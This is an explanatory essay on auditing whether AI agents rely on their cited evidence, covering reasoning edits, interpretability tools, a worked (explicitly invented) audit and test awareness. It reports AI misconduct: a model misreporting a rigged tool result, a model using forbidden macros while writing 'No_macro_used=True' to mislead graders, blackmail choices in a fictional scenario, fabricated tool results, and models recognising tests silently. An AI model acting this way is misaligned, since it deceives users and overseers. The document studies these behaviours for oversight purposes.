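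Models can correct their reasoning in this way. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning of nine open models on problems that all of them could solve. They made seven kinds of change, from harmless rewording to wrong steps and invented facts, and let each model continue eight times. The models nearly always recovered. For example, in a problem about a two-digit number, they inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9, and the model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and set up the correct equation.

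Expressions of doubt normally made up about 15 per cent of sentences. They jumped after most kinds of edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the edit was an invented fact, seven of the nine models also wrote 11 to 22 per cent more than in their original reasoning. The models were therefore reacting to the edited text, even though their answers stayed the same.

Von Recum and colleagues have some evidence that such a correction can affect a model's answer, rather than being written only for show. On logic problems, they inserted the start of an unrelated train of thought early in the reasoning and then added the word "Wait". Adding "Wait" raised the share of problems that models usually got right by 20.5 percentage points. When they inserted an invented fact instead, adding "Wait" raised that share by only about one point.

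An auditor can separate decorative reasoning from error correction by varying the edit. Suppose the retailer's agent has noted that sales were 48.2 billion, and the auditor changes the note:

| Edit to the agent's note | If the note is decorative | If the agent reads and checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 482 billion | Answers 48.2 billion, usually without comment | Answers 48.2 billion, often after questioning the note |
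| 48.9 billion, with all related figures adjusted | Answers 48.2 billion | Often answers 48.9 billion |
| 48.9 billion, with a reliable message that the company has restated its sales | Answers 48.2 billion | Answers 48.9 billion |

The climate example resembles the first row, where both kinds of agent give the same answer. Comparing absurd edits with plausible ones is more informative, because only an agent that reads the note will treat them differently. If an agent rejects even plausible edits without comment, the auditor still cannot tell whether it ignored the note or read it and corrected the error.

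Models can also silently correct errors in reasoning that no one has edited. Barez and colleagues describe a model that gives the long side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and then uses 13 in the next step. A close reading of the trace shows that the 13 came from something other than the written calculation.

### Text the model did not write

All of these edits add wording that the model probably wouldn't have chosen, and it may respond to the unfamiliar wording as well as the meaning. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about half its normal level and stayed there. Paraphrasing reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including those that introduced false statements, apparently because the models continued in the new, more confident style and checked their work less.

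Macar and colleagues compared two ways of adding doubts or ethical concerns to a model's reasoning, using a fictional scenario in which models often decide to blackmail a man over an affair. They first inserted sentences that were handwritten, or taken from another model or from a different run of the same model. These sentences had almost no effect on how often the models chose blackmail. The researchers then had the model write many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. Those had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely. A sentence chosen this way may contain more than the intended doubt, such as the start of a new plan, but the contrast is still a good reason to distrust a null result from handwritten edits.

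Deleting a sentence can also mislead because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly affected the decision. Statements that set out a plan were harder to remove and affected the decision more, so a single deletion would have understated their importance.

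Auditors of commercial models have fewer options because, as Han and colleagues found, companies often prevent outsiders from editing a model's reasoning. When the researchers put the flawed argument in an ordinary message instead, the models often treated it as the user's own. In those cases, an unchanged answer shows only that the model disagreed with the user.

### When the model does not need its reasoning

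On easy questions, models often have the answer before they write anything. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) cut two models' reasoning short at many points and forced them to answer. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the forced answers were already highly accurate at the beginning of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of questions, accuracy started much lower and rose gradually as the models wrote more.

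Whether a question is easy depends on the model. Lanham and colleagues found that a 175-billion-parameter model gave the same answer with and without reasoning more often than a 13-billion-parameter one on seven of the eight sets of questions. On addition problems, answers stayed the same more often for larger models and for shorter sums. As models improve, their reasoning will therefore seem less important on any fixed test, even if they still depend on it for harder problems.

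Reasoning that a model doesn't need to reach its answer can still be correct and useful. Even if the retailer's agent can recall the revenue, its written calculation may be sound, and a reader can check it against the filing. But the calculation is poor evidence of how the agent got the figure, and the answer may be right even if the calculation is flawed.

Written reasoning affects the answer more when the model does poorly without it. On AQuA, Lanham and colleagues' model scored 28 per cent without reasoning, not far above the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options, and removing the reasoning changed over 60 per cent of its answers. Barez and colleagues accept that on hard tasks the written steps can be part of the computation, which makes them more useful for spotting misbehaviour that takes planning. The steps may still omit a hint that influenced them. They may also help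 for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Barez and colleagues cite work in which models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning.

An auditor can therefore begin by asking the agent several times for the answer without written reasoning. Suppose the agent must convert the sales of twelve foreign divisions into dollars and add them up, and it always fails without writing down the steps. If the auditor then corrupts one conversion and the agent still reaches the right total, it must have repaired the conversion along the way, because it cannot have had the total from the start. The repair may be visible in the later steps. If the agent can give the total immediately, an unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the agent may have repaired the conversion or had the total from the start.

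## Looking inside the model for the source of an answer

When the retailer's filing and the model's memory both give 48.2 billion, altering the filing cannot show which of them produced the original answer. Researchers who can see inside the model can study the original run instead. Each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token the model reads or writes. Activations may differ depending on whether the model is copying a figure, recalling it or working it out. Reading them requires an open model or the developer's cooperation, so outside auditors of commercial agents usually can't do it.

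### The tool that returned 492

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an investigation of this kind. Automated tests had found that when a tool returned a wrong or surprising result, the model sometimes claimed that the tool had returned the expected result. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

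From the outside, this is a replacement test in which the answer did not follow the evidence. The model might have overlooked the 492, silently corrected it or tried to deceive the user. The instructions made deception a serious possibility. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, though they also told the model to report results accurately.

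Anthropic first examined learned features, which are patterns that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, has learned to pick out of the activations. Researchers label these features by looking at the texts in which they are most active. Features related to bugs and deception were active in this transcript, so Anthropic suspected an intent to deceive.

It then computed an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly features influenced one another and the model's next word. The graph showed two competing pathways:

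- A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool return and pushed the model towards 492.
- A feature for "ends in 91" was active on the user's question. The model had worked out the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool, and this pushed it towards 491.

The model drew on both when it wrote its answer, but more strongly on its own earlier calculation.

Features linked to deception and mistakes became active on the tokens after the answer. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to describe activations in words. For the token after "491", the oracle described the assistant as about to "complete a deceptive response". When Anthropic had the model write the user's next message, the replies included "hmm, are you sure?" Anthropic concluded that the 491 came from the earlier calculation, and that the model recognized only afterwards that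 its report was misleading.

### What the case shows about origin and intent

The evidence about where 491 came from is fairly good. The model calculated it, without reading it and perhaps without remembering it, so reading and memory are not the only possible sources of an answer. The graph also shows that the tool return influenced the model, but the calculation had more influence on the answer.

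Attribution graphs are approximate, however. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that such a graph describes a substitute network, trained to imitate the model in a more readable form, and holds for the real model only if the substitute is accurate. The paper regards intervention as the stronger check and gives a well-known example. Claude Haiku 3.5 answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph contained an intermediate feature for Texas. When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the real model answered "Sacramento". The equivalent test here, which Anthropic does not report doing, would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature and see whether the model then reports 492.

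The evidence about intent is weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to deception only at the token "491". Activations at that token reflect the model processing an answer it has already chosen, so the timing is evidence against a plan to deceive. But sparse autoencoders miss some concepts, and a plan could have been present in a form that none of these methods detected.

The meaning of the later signals is also unclear. The oracle described the assistant as giving a "subtly wrong answer", although 491 was right and only the claim about the tool was false. It seems to have detected a mismatch without identifying what was wrong. A model that reads two conflicting numbers in a transcript might represent deception much as a human reader would, whatever caused the conflict. The question "are you sure?" would be better evidence if Anthropic had counted how often the model writes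 it after an accurate report.

This is also a single episode, which Anthropic presents as a simplified diagram, so it doesn't show how often the same mechanism causes misreported results. The two sources disagreed in this case, which made their pathways easy to tell apart. If the retailer's filing and the model's memory both pushed towards "48.2 billion", a graph would have to attribute the answer partly to each. Even the source with the larger contribution might not have been necessary, because the other might have been enough and parts of a network can compensate for one another.

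Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, may handle some tool problems better. According to hugobowne's summary of its system card, earlier models often made up calls and results for tools they didn't have, whereas Mythos Preview said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. This comparison covers only missing tools, so it doesn't show whether the newer model still overrides a real tool's result without saying so.

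In another case from the Mythos Preview audit, the internal evidence suggested that the model intended to deceive. The instructions prohibited macros, but the model used one and added "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions of the model's activations characterized this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. The model wrote none of that reasoning in its output.

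### Why attention is not proof of use

Attention weights are easy to extract and display, but heavy attention to the filing does not prove that the agent used it. In the arithmetic case, the model attended to the tool's 492 but reported 491.

Researchers have argued about whether attention explains a model's predictions since Jain and Wallace (2019) published *Attention is not Explanation*. They tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, on tasks such as classifying film reviews. The words with the most attention often differed from the words that mattered most according to gradients or leave-one-out tests. They also searched for very different attention weights that would leave a prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. If a network would classify a review as negative whether it attended to "waste" or to words that express no opinion, its attention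 to "waste" is a poor explanation of the prediction.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each example and left the rest of the network unchanged, so a trained model might never produce those weights. They instead trained complete models to match the original predictions while attending to different words, which proved harder. On some of the datasets, a model that gave every word equal weight did about as well as the original, so attention could explain little about the predictions there. The original weights also helped a simpler model more than the altered ones did, which suggests that the original weights had captured something real about which words matter.

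Both papers can be right. Attention weights can carry information about which words are important, as Wiegreffe and Pinter argue, but because different weights can produce the same answer, a high weight does not establish that the answer depended on a word. Tests by DeYoung and colleagues support the same caution, since deleting the most-attended words sometimes did hardly more damage than deleting random ones.

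A further difficulty in large language models is that the activations at one token also hold information from earlier tokens. When Claude Opus 4.6 attended to the user's question, it retrieved the number 491, which was not in the question. A map of its attention would have shown which tokens it attended to, but not what information it retrieved from them. Similarly, an agent could attend to the words "net sales" in a filing and retrieve a figure it had recalled while reading them.

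### Classifiers for context and memory

Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict some property of its answer. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, trained probes to predict whether an answer would come from the prompt or from memory. They wrote prompts that contradicted what each model knew, so that the answer showed which source the model had used. Activations in the middle layers were the most informative, especially at the words that express the relation, such as "is the capital of".

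This shows that activations differ between the two kinds of answer, as Mirage Probes found for questions about images. But an auditor needs the probe most when the filing and the model's memory agree, and those cases can't be labeled from the answer, which would be the same either way. A probe trained only on contradictions might have learned signs of conflict, or of how the model resolves it, that are absent when the two agree. A partial check would be to test the probe on invented companies, whose figures must come from the document, and on famous companies with no document, whose figures must come from memory. The two sets would differ in other ways too, so a good score would be encouraging but not conclusive.

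### Translating activations into words

A probe answers one question that the researcher chose in advance. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, produces an open-ended description instead. One copy of the model turns an activation into a few sentences, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from those sentences. The researchers train both to make the rebuilt version as close as possible to the original, and measure success as

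variance explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations / error of always guessing the average activation).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Their autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

In the arithmetic case, these descriptions also suggested that the model had calculated 491 in advance and returned to that result. The descriptions also have some causal connection to behaviour. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to mention a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

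Šekrst and Geld argue that accurately rebuilding an activation from a description does not show that the description is true. Suppose a description says that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the second could be false without lowering the score. Their argument is persuasive, and it matters here because "the model is recalling the figure from memory" is also a claim about what the model is doing. The rhyme experiment does not resolve this problem, since changing a word can move the activation to the right place even if the description is wrong about what the activation does.

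The descriptions also contain many plainly false claims, such as quotations that do not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that on other models, unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful, and proposes a training method that limits the increase. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for broad themes and for claims that recur over several tokens, which are more often true. They could verify this only for claims about the text, because there are no known correct answers for checking claims about what the model was thinking.

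### Can these tools predict what would change an answer?

Saying that a model used evidence is a claim about what it would do if the evidence were different, so the most relevant test of these tools is whether they help predict that. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran such a test on behaviour found in ordinary conversations. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

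Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, received the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also consult sparse autoencoder features, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its estimates. Their outputs usually mentioned both what was edited and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that did change the behaviour.

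The researchers excluded tools that intervene on the model, so the result does not count against experiments like the one with Dallas. The edits also covered all kinds of prompts, and the tools might do better on the narrower question of whether a figure came from a document.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal what caused its answer. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked by a black square, then one more with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether it had caused the error. A judge then had to work out the cause from a description of the model's activations. The descriptions became more helpful early in training, but further training and improvements to the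 method didn't help any more. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

The same descriptions revealed what the model had represented well. Qwen3-8B identified the native language of an essay's writer more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. Bazzani and Mossing also gave it clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the runs in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". Such phrases could alert an auditor to a fabricated tool result, but the scores varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use them to compare methods. Because every run they kept contained a fabrication, the test could not measure false alarms.

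On this evidence, descriptions of activations can provide useful leads but are too unreliable to establish the source of an answer on their own. Anthropic nevertheless sees a growing need for tools that inspect activations directly. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) explains the concern that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

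The computation required is another obstacle. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The retailer's annual filing alone would exceed that. An auditor with access to the model could instead describe only the tokens around "48.2 billion" in the agent's answer. If those descriptions repeatedly mentioned a remembered figure, the auditor would have good reason to alter the filing and see whether the answer changed.

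## Designing an audit of an agent's use of evidence

An auditor who cannot see inside a model can still learn a lot by combining removal, replacement and replay. Suppose an investment firm uses an agent to look up company revenues. For each request, the agent searches for the company's annual filing, reads it and reports a figure with a link to the filing. The firm wants to know whether the figures depend on the filings. The audit below and its results are invented.

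### The claim and the evidence

The auditor writes down a claim specific enough for the results to contradict. "The agent uses its filings" is too vague, so the claim states the requests, the change and the pass mark: for at least 95 per cent of the firm's revenue requests, the agent's figure would change if the figure in the cited filing changed. This claim doesn't cover whether the figures are correct or whether the filings support them, which the auditor can check separately by reading the filings.

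The auditor also decides in advance what counts as a failure. The agent fails if it keeps the old figure after the filing changes, or if it cites a filing it never opened.

The auditor then draws 120 requests at random from the firm's log, with no more than one per company, and lists every place where the agent could find each figure:

- the income statement and any other page of the filing that repeats the figure
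- numbers from which the agent could calculate it
- search snippets, press releases and news stories
- the model's memory

### Running the audit

1. **Run the agent normally.** It gives a figure and cites a filing for all 120 requests. In six cases, the trace shows that it never opened the filing, so these are already failures.
2. **Run it without the evidence.** With no tools or documents, the model gives the right revenue for 50 of the 120 companies.
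3. **Rerun it unchanged.** The auditor restores each of the other 114 runs to the moment before the filing arrives and lets the agent continue. It repeats its figure in 110 cases. In the other four, it reports a different quantity, such as sales including membership fees.
4. **Replace one value.** The auditor restores the same moment and changes the revenue throughout the filing, along with any growth rates and totals that depend on it. Of the 110 stable cases, the agent gives the new figure in 101 and the old one in nine.
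5. **Send a matched uninformative return.** The agent receives a filing of the same length and format with no revenue figure. It reports that the figure is missing in 92 of the 110 cases and gives the old figure in 18.

Combining the results for each request gives seven patterns:

| Without tools | Altered filing | Filing with no figure | Requests | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or no figure | New figure | Reports it missing | 65 | The answer depends on the filing, and memory is an unlikely source |
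| Right figure | New figure | Reports it missing | 25 | The answer depends on the filing, but the agent may have recalled the original figure and then checked it |
| Right figure | New figure | Old figure | 11 | The agent follows the filing if it contains a figure, but can answer without one |
| Right figure | Old figure | Old figure | 7 | The answer does not depend on the filing's figure, which the agent may have ignored or rejected |
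| Either | Old figure | Reports it missing | 2 | The filing affects the answer, but something made the agent keep the old figure |
| Either | Unclear | Unclear | 4 | None, because the answer varies even when nothing changes |
| Either | Not tested | Not tested | 6 | The agent did not read the filing it cited |

### Replaying the failures

The auditor replays the nine cases where the agent kept the old figure, starting with the two in which it had reported a missing figure. In both, the auditor had overlooked a footnote from which the agent could calculate the original revenue. After the auditor corrects the footnotes, the agent gives the new figure both times. The error was in the test, so these two cases no longer count as failures.

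The auditor continues each of the other seven runs ten more times with the altered filing. In five cases the agent gives the old figure every time, and in the other two it does so four and six times. The two intermittent cases still count as failures because the audit estimates how often a single run fails. It probably missed other intermittent failures because the agent happened to follow the filing.

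Replaying only the failures would bias the audit, because it could lower the failure count but never raise it. The auditor therefore also replays 20 randomly chosen passes ten times each, and the agent gives the new figure in 198 of the 200 continuations.

The final count is 13 failures in 120 requests, or 10.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 18 per cent. The claim is therefore false for this agent. Counting the four unclear cases as failures would raise the estimate to 14 per cent.

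The agent followed the altered filing for all 66 companies that were unfamiliar to the model, but kept the old figure for 7 of the 44 familiar ones. An audit using only invented companies might have found no failures of this kind. The agent also gave a figure from memory in 18 of the 110 cases where the filing contained none. The claim doesn't cover this behaviour, but the firm would want to know about it.

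### How many cases are enough

If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a failure occurs in 5 per cent of runs, 59 runs give a 95 per cent chance of it occurring at least once, since the chance that it never occurs is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. A failure that occurs in 1 per cent of runs requires 299 runs for the same chance.

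The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the failure rate when an audit finds no failures. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p* gives the highest failure rate at which *n* runs would still produce no failures one time in twenty. For small rates, this is roughly 3/*n*. If 59 runs produce no failures, the rate is below about 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and if 300 runs produce none, it is below about 1 per cent. For the 66 companies that the model did not know, the limit is 3/66, or 4.5 per cent.

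Fifty-nine runs support a limit of 5 per cent only if none of them fails. An auditor who wants to allow one failure needs 93 runs, and allowing two requires 124. The auditor must choose the number of runs beforehand, because continuing until the results look good makes the audit too easy to pass.

These calculations also assume that the test detects every failure. If a model judge misses a fifth of them, a 5 per cent failure rate looks like 4 per cent, and the auditor needs 74 runs for the same chance of detecting a failure.

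### Why repeated runs are not independent cases

This calculation does not apply to 59 runs of the question about one retailer. If the model has memorized that retailer's revenue and relies on its memory, nearly every run will fail; otherwise, nearly every run will pass. Either way, the runs provide a lot of information about how the model handles this question but very little about how it handles the firm's other requests.

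The replays in the worked audit show the same pattern. The agent gave the old figure in 60 of 70 continuations for the seven failures and in 2 of 200 for the passes. A second run therefore usually gave the same result as the first.

If an auditor runs *m* questions *k* times each, a common estimate of how many independent runs they are worth is

*mk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures how similar the results for one question are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Twelve companies with five runs each make 60 runs. If ρ is 0.8, they are worth only 60 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 14. A clean result would then limit the failure rate to roughly 19 per cent instead of 5.

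Repeated runs are still useful for measuring random variation and finding intermittent failures, and an auditor needs them to subtract noise, as in the δ correction. But to estimate a failure rate, it is usually better to use extra runs on new companies. Even different companies may not be fully independent, for instance if the same firm prepared their filings from one template.

### What existing audit systems record

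Existing tools mostly cover the step in which the auditor reruns the agent unchanged. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs on two invented financial tasks, one of which was deciding what to do about a faulty trading record. It compared the agents' decisions, the tools they called and the order of the calls.

On the faulty records, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs for 84 per cent of cases. It called the same set of tools in all three for 56 per cent, and called them in the same order for 26 per cent. For example, it chose to quarantine a record with a negative trade price in every run, but only one run also called the tool that refers a case to a person. Comparing the decisions alone would not have revealed this difference.

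Measures of this kind depend on the number of runs. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that chooses one answer 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent. Three runs will all agree 73 per cent of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), but eight will all agree only 43 per cent of the time. The study ran local models eight times per case and hosted models three times, so the two groups' scores are not directly comparable.

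*Replayable Financial Agents* also defines a score for whether the evidence available in a run supports an answer:

support score = supported claims / checkable claims.

It leaves measuring this score to future work. The logs could not have been used to measure it, because the software had replaced the tools' outputs with empty lists in some of them. The software also filled in a default decision when it could not find one in an agent's answer. The logs do not distinguish these defaults from real decisions, so some of the agreement may be between defaults.

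Khatchadourian's follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (2026), recorded more detail, including the inputs and results of each tool call. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each ran the same kinds of task three times. On average, 94 to 95 per cent of runs gave the most common decision for their case, but only 45 to 52 per cent followed the most common path when inputs and results were compared too. In one case, Sonnet called the same four tools in the same order every time, but worded one search differently. One run found no history of similar problems, while the other two found an entry covering 50 earlier cases. All three reached the same decision.

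Recording more helps only if the record is complete. Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or all of the calls from the records of 48 runs that agreed perfectly. Agreement stayed perfect because the same information was missing each time. A check for tools that the task required caught half of the incomplete records, and a comparison with a separate log of completed calls caught all of them. The firm's auditor should therefore keep a log on the tool's side as well as the agent's trace. Otherwise, a missing entry could make it look as if the agent never opened a filing.

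The replays in both studies kept each case fixed, so they did not test whether the agent used the evidence. An agent that ignored the filing and always recalled the same figure would score perfectly on repeatability. In separate tests on banking tasks, Khatchadourian varied the visible evidence to see if this changed the verdicts on whether to permit an agent's actions.

### Checking answers while the agent works

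An audit estimates how often an agent fails but can't identify which future answers the firm should distrust. Asadi and colleagues propose comparing each answer, as the system produces it, with the answer the model gives without the evidence. They point to a companion study, *MARCUS* (O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues, 2026), which built such a check into a system for interpreting heart tests. In that system, three specialist models read electrical recordings, ultrasound and MRI scans, and a coordinating program combines their answers.

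AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), the guide to the system's code, describes the check:

1. The program rewords the question three times, sends each version to the specialist model and compares the answers.
2. It sends the question again without the image.
3. It calculates a confidence score, which is higher when the reworded questions get the same answer and the question without the image gets a different one. If the score is low, the system declines to answer or adds a warning.

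*MARCUS Evaluation Framework* reports a mirage rate of 0 per cent for the whole system, compared with about 38 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think and 30 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It defines a mirage as a false report of an abnormality that the model makes both with and without the image, which is narrower than the definition in *Mirage*.

The zero is less impressive than it looks because, by the framework's own description, the mirage rate is zero "by design". An answer counts as a mirage only if it is similar with and without the image, and the system suppresses such answers. The other models ran without this filter, so the comparison does not show that the specialist models use images better. Asadi and colleagues note that the specialist models produce mirages on their own.

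The number of good answers the filter blocks matters more. Asadi and colleagues report that it preserved diagnostic accuracy, and O'Sullivan and colleagues report 70 per cent accuracy on cases that combine several kinds of heart test, compared with 22 to 28 per cent for leading general models. These results are encouraging, but this kind of check could work much less well on evidence that models often already know.

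For the firm's agent, the model could give the right figure without tools in 44 of the 110 stable cases. Comparing answers with and without the filing would flag all 44, but only seven of those answers failed the replacement test. The comparison would catch all seven failures but also raise 37 false alarms. It would be more useful for choosing which answers to test with an altered filing than for blocking answers.

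The check also takes extra computation. In *MARCUS*, each question to a specialist model requires at least four calls instead of one. For the firm's agent, asking the model once without tools would take little computation compared with reading a long filing, but repeating the whole search for three rewordings would multiply the computation by three or four.

### Agents that recognize a test

An agent may behave differently if it recognizes that the auditor has altered a filing. It might read more carefully than usual, which would hide failures, or reject a figure it would normally accept, which would create false failures.

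The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well models recognize its tests. Anthropic published these results in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card in February 2026:

| Model | Mentions being evaluated (%) | Picks the evaluation from a pair (%) | Recognizes a single evaluation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4 | 62 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0 | 72 | 12.5 |
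| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 80 | 45.5 |

Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at recognizing a test but mentioned it least often. Even if an agent's trace never mentions a test, then, an auditor cannot assume that the agent is unaware of one. When a model has to pick the evaluation from a pair, guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The figures for single evaluations are harder to interpret, because a model that called everything an evaluation would score 100 per cent.

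Remarks about being tested can also become more common for other reasons. According to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30 per cent more such remarks than Opus 4.6 did in Anthropic's tests, mainly because it refused more requests and worded its refusals differently.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests gave models a chance to sabotage AI safety research, which is much more suspicious than a request for a revenue figure. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish between clues in the task that it is a test and clues in the environment, such as unrealistic tool outputs. To separate the two, they took coding tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and reran them in a simulated version of it. Most models did worse than chance at telling the simulated sessions from the real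 ones, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. The models still rated the sabotage scenarios, run in the same simulated environment, as more like tests than real sessions.

An auditor can probably avoid many of the clues that reveal a test by using real requests and the agent's normal tools. Replay makes this easier, because everything before the altered filing comes from a real run. The auditor can then show the model pairs of traces, one with an altered filing and one without, and ask which is the test. Accuracy close to 50 per cent would suggest that the model cannot tell them apart, though it might notice something during a task that it does not report when asked later.

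### Unrepresentative cases and training on the test

The 10.8 per cent failure rate applies to requests like those in the firm's log. If analysts start asking about smaller companies, the model will have memorised fewer of the figures and the rate may fall. Scanned filings or a new version of the model could raise it. The auditor should therefore draw the main sample from real use and add invented cases only for specific questions.

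An audit also becomes less informative if the developer trains the agent to pass it. Training on altered filings would reward the agent for copying whatever figure it receives, so it could pass every replacement test while also copying figures from records marked "test data". An agent trained to report missing evidence could still ignore evidence that is present. The gains from this training may also fade in later models, as happened after OpenAI trained GPT-5 on missing images.

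To guard against this, the auditor can withhold some companies and kinds of change from the developer, and use new ones in each audit. Some of these hidden cases should contain figures the agent ought to reject.
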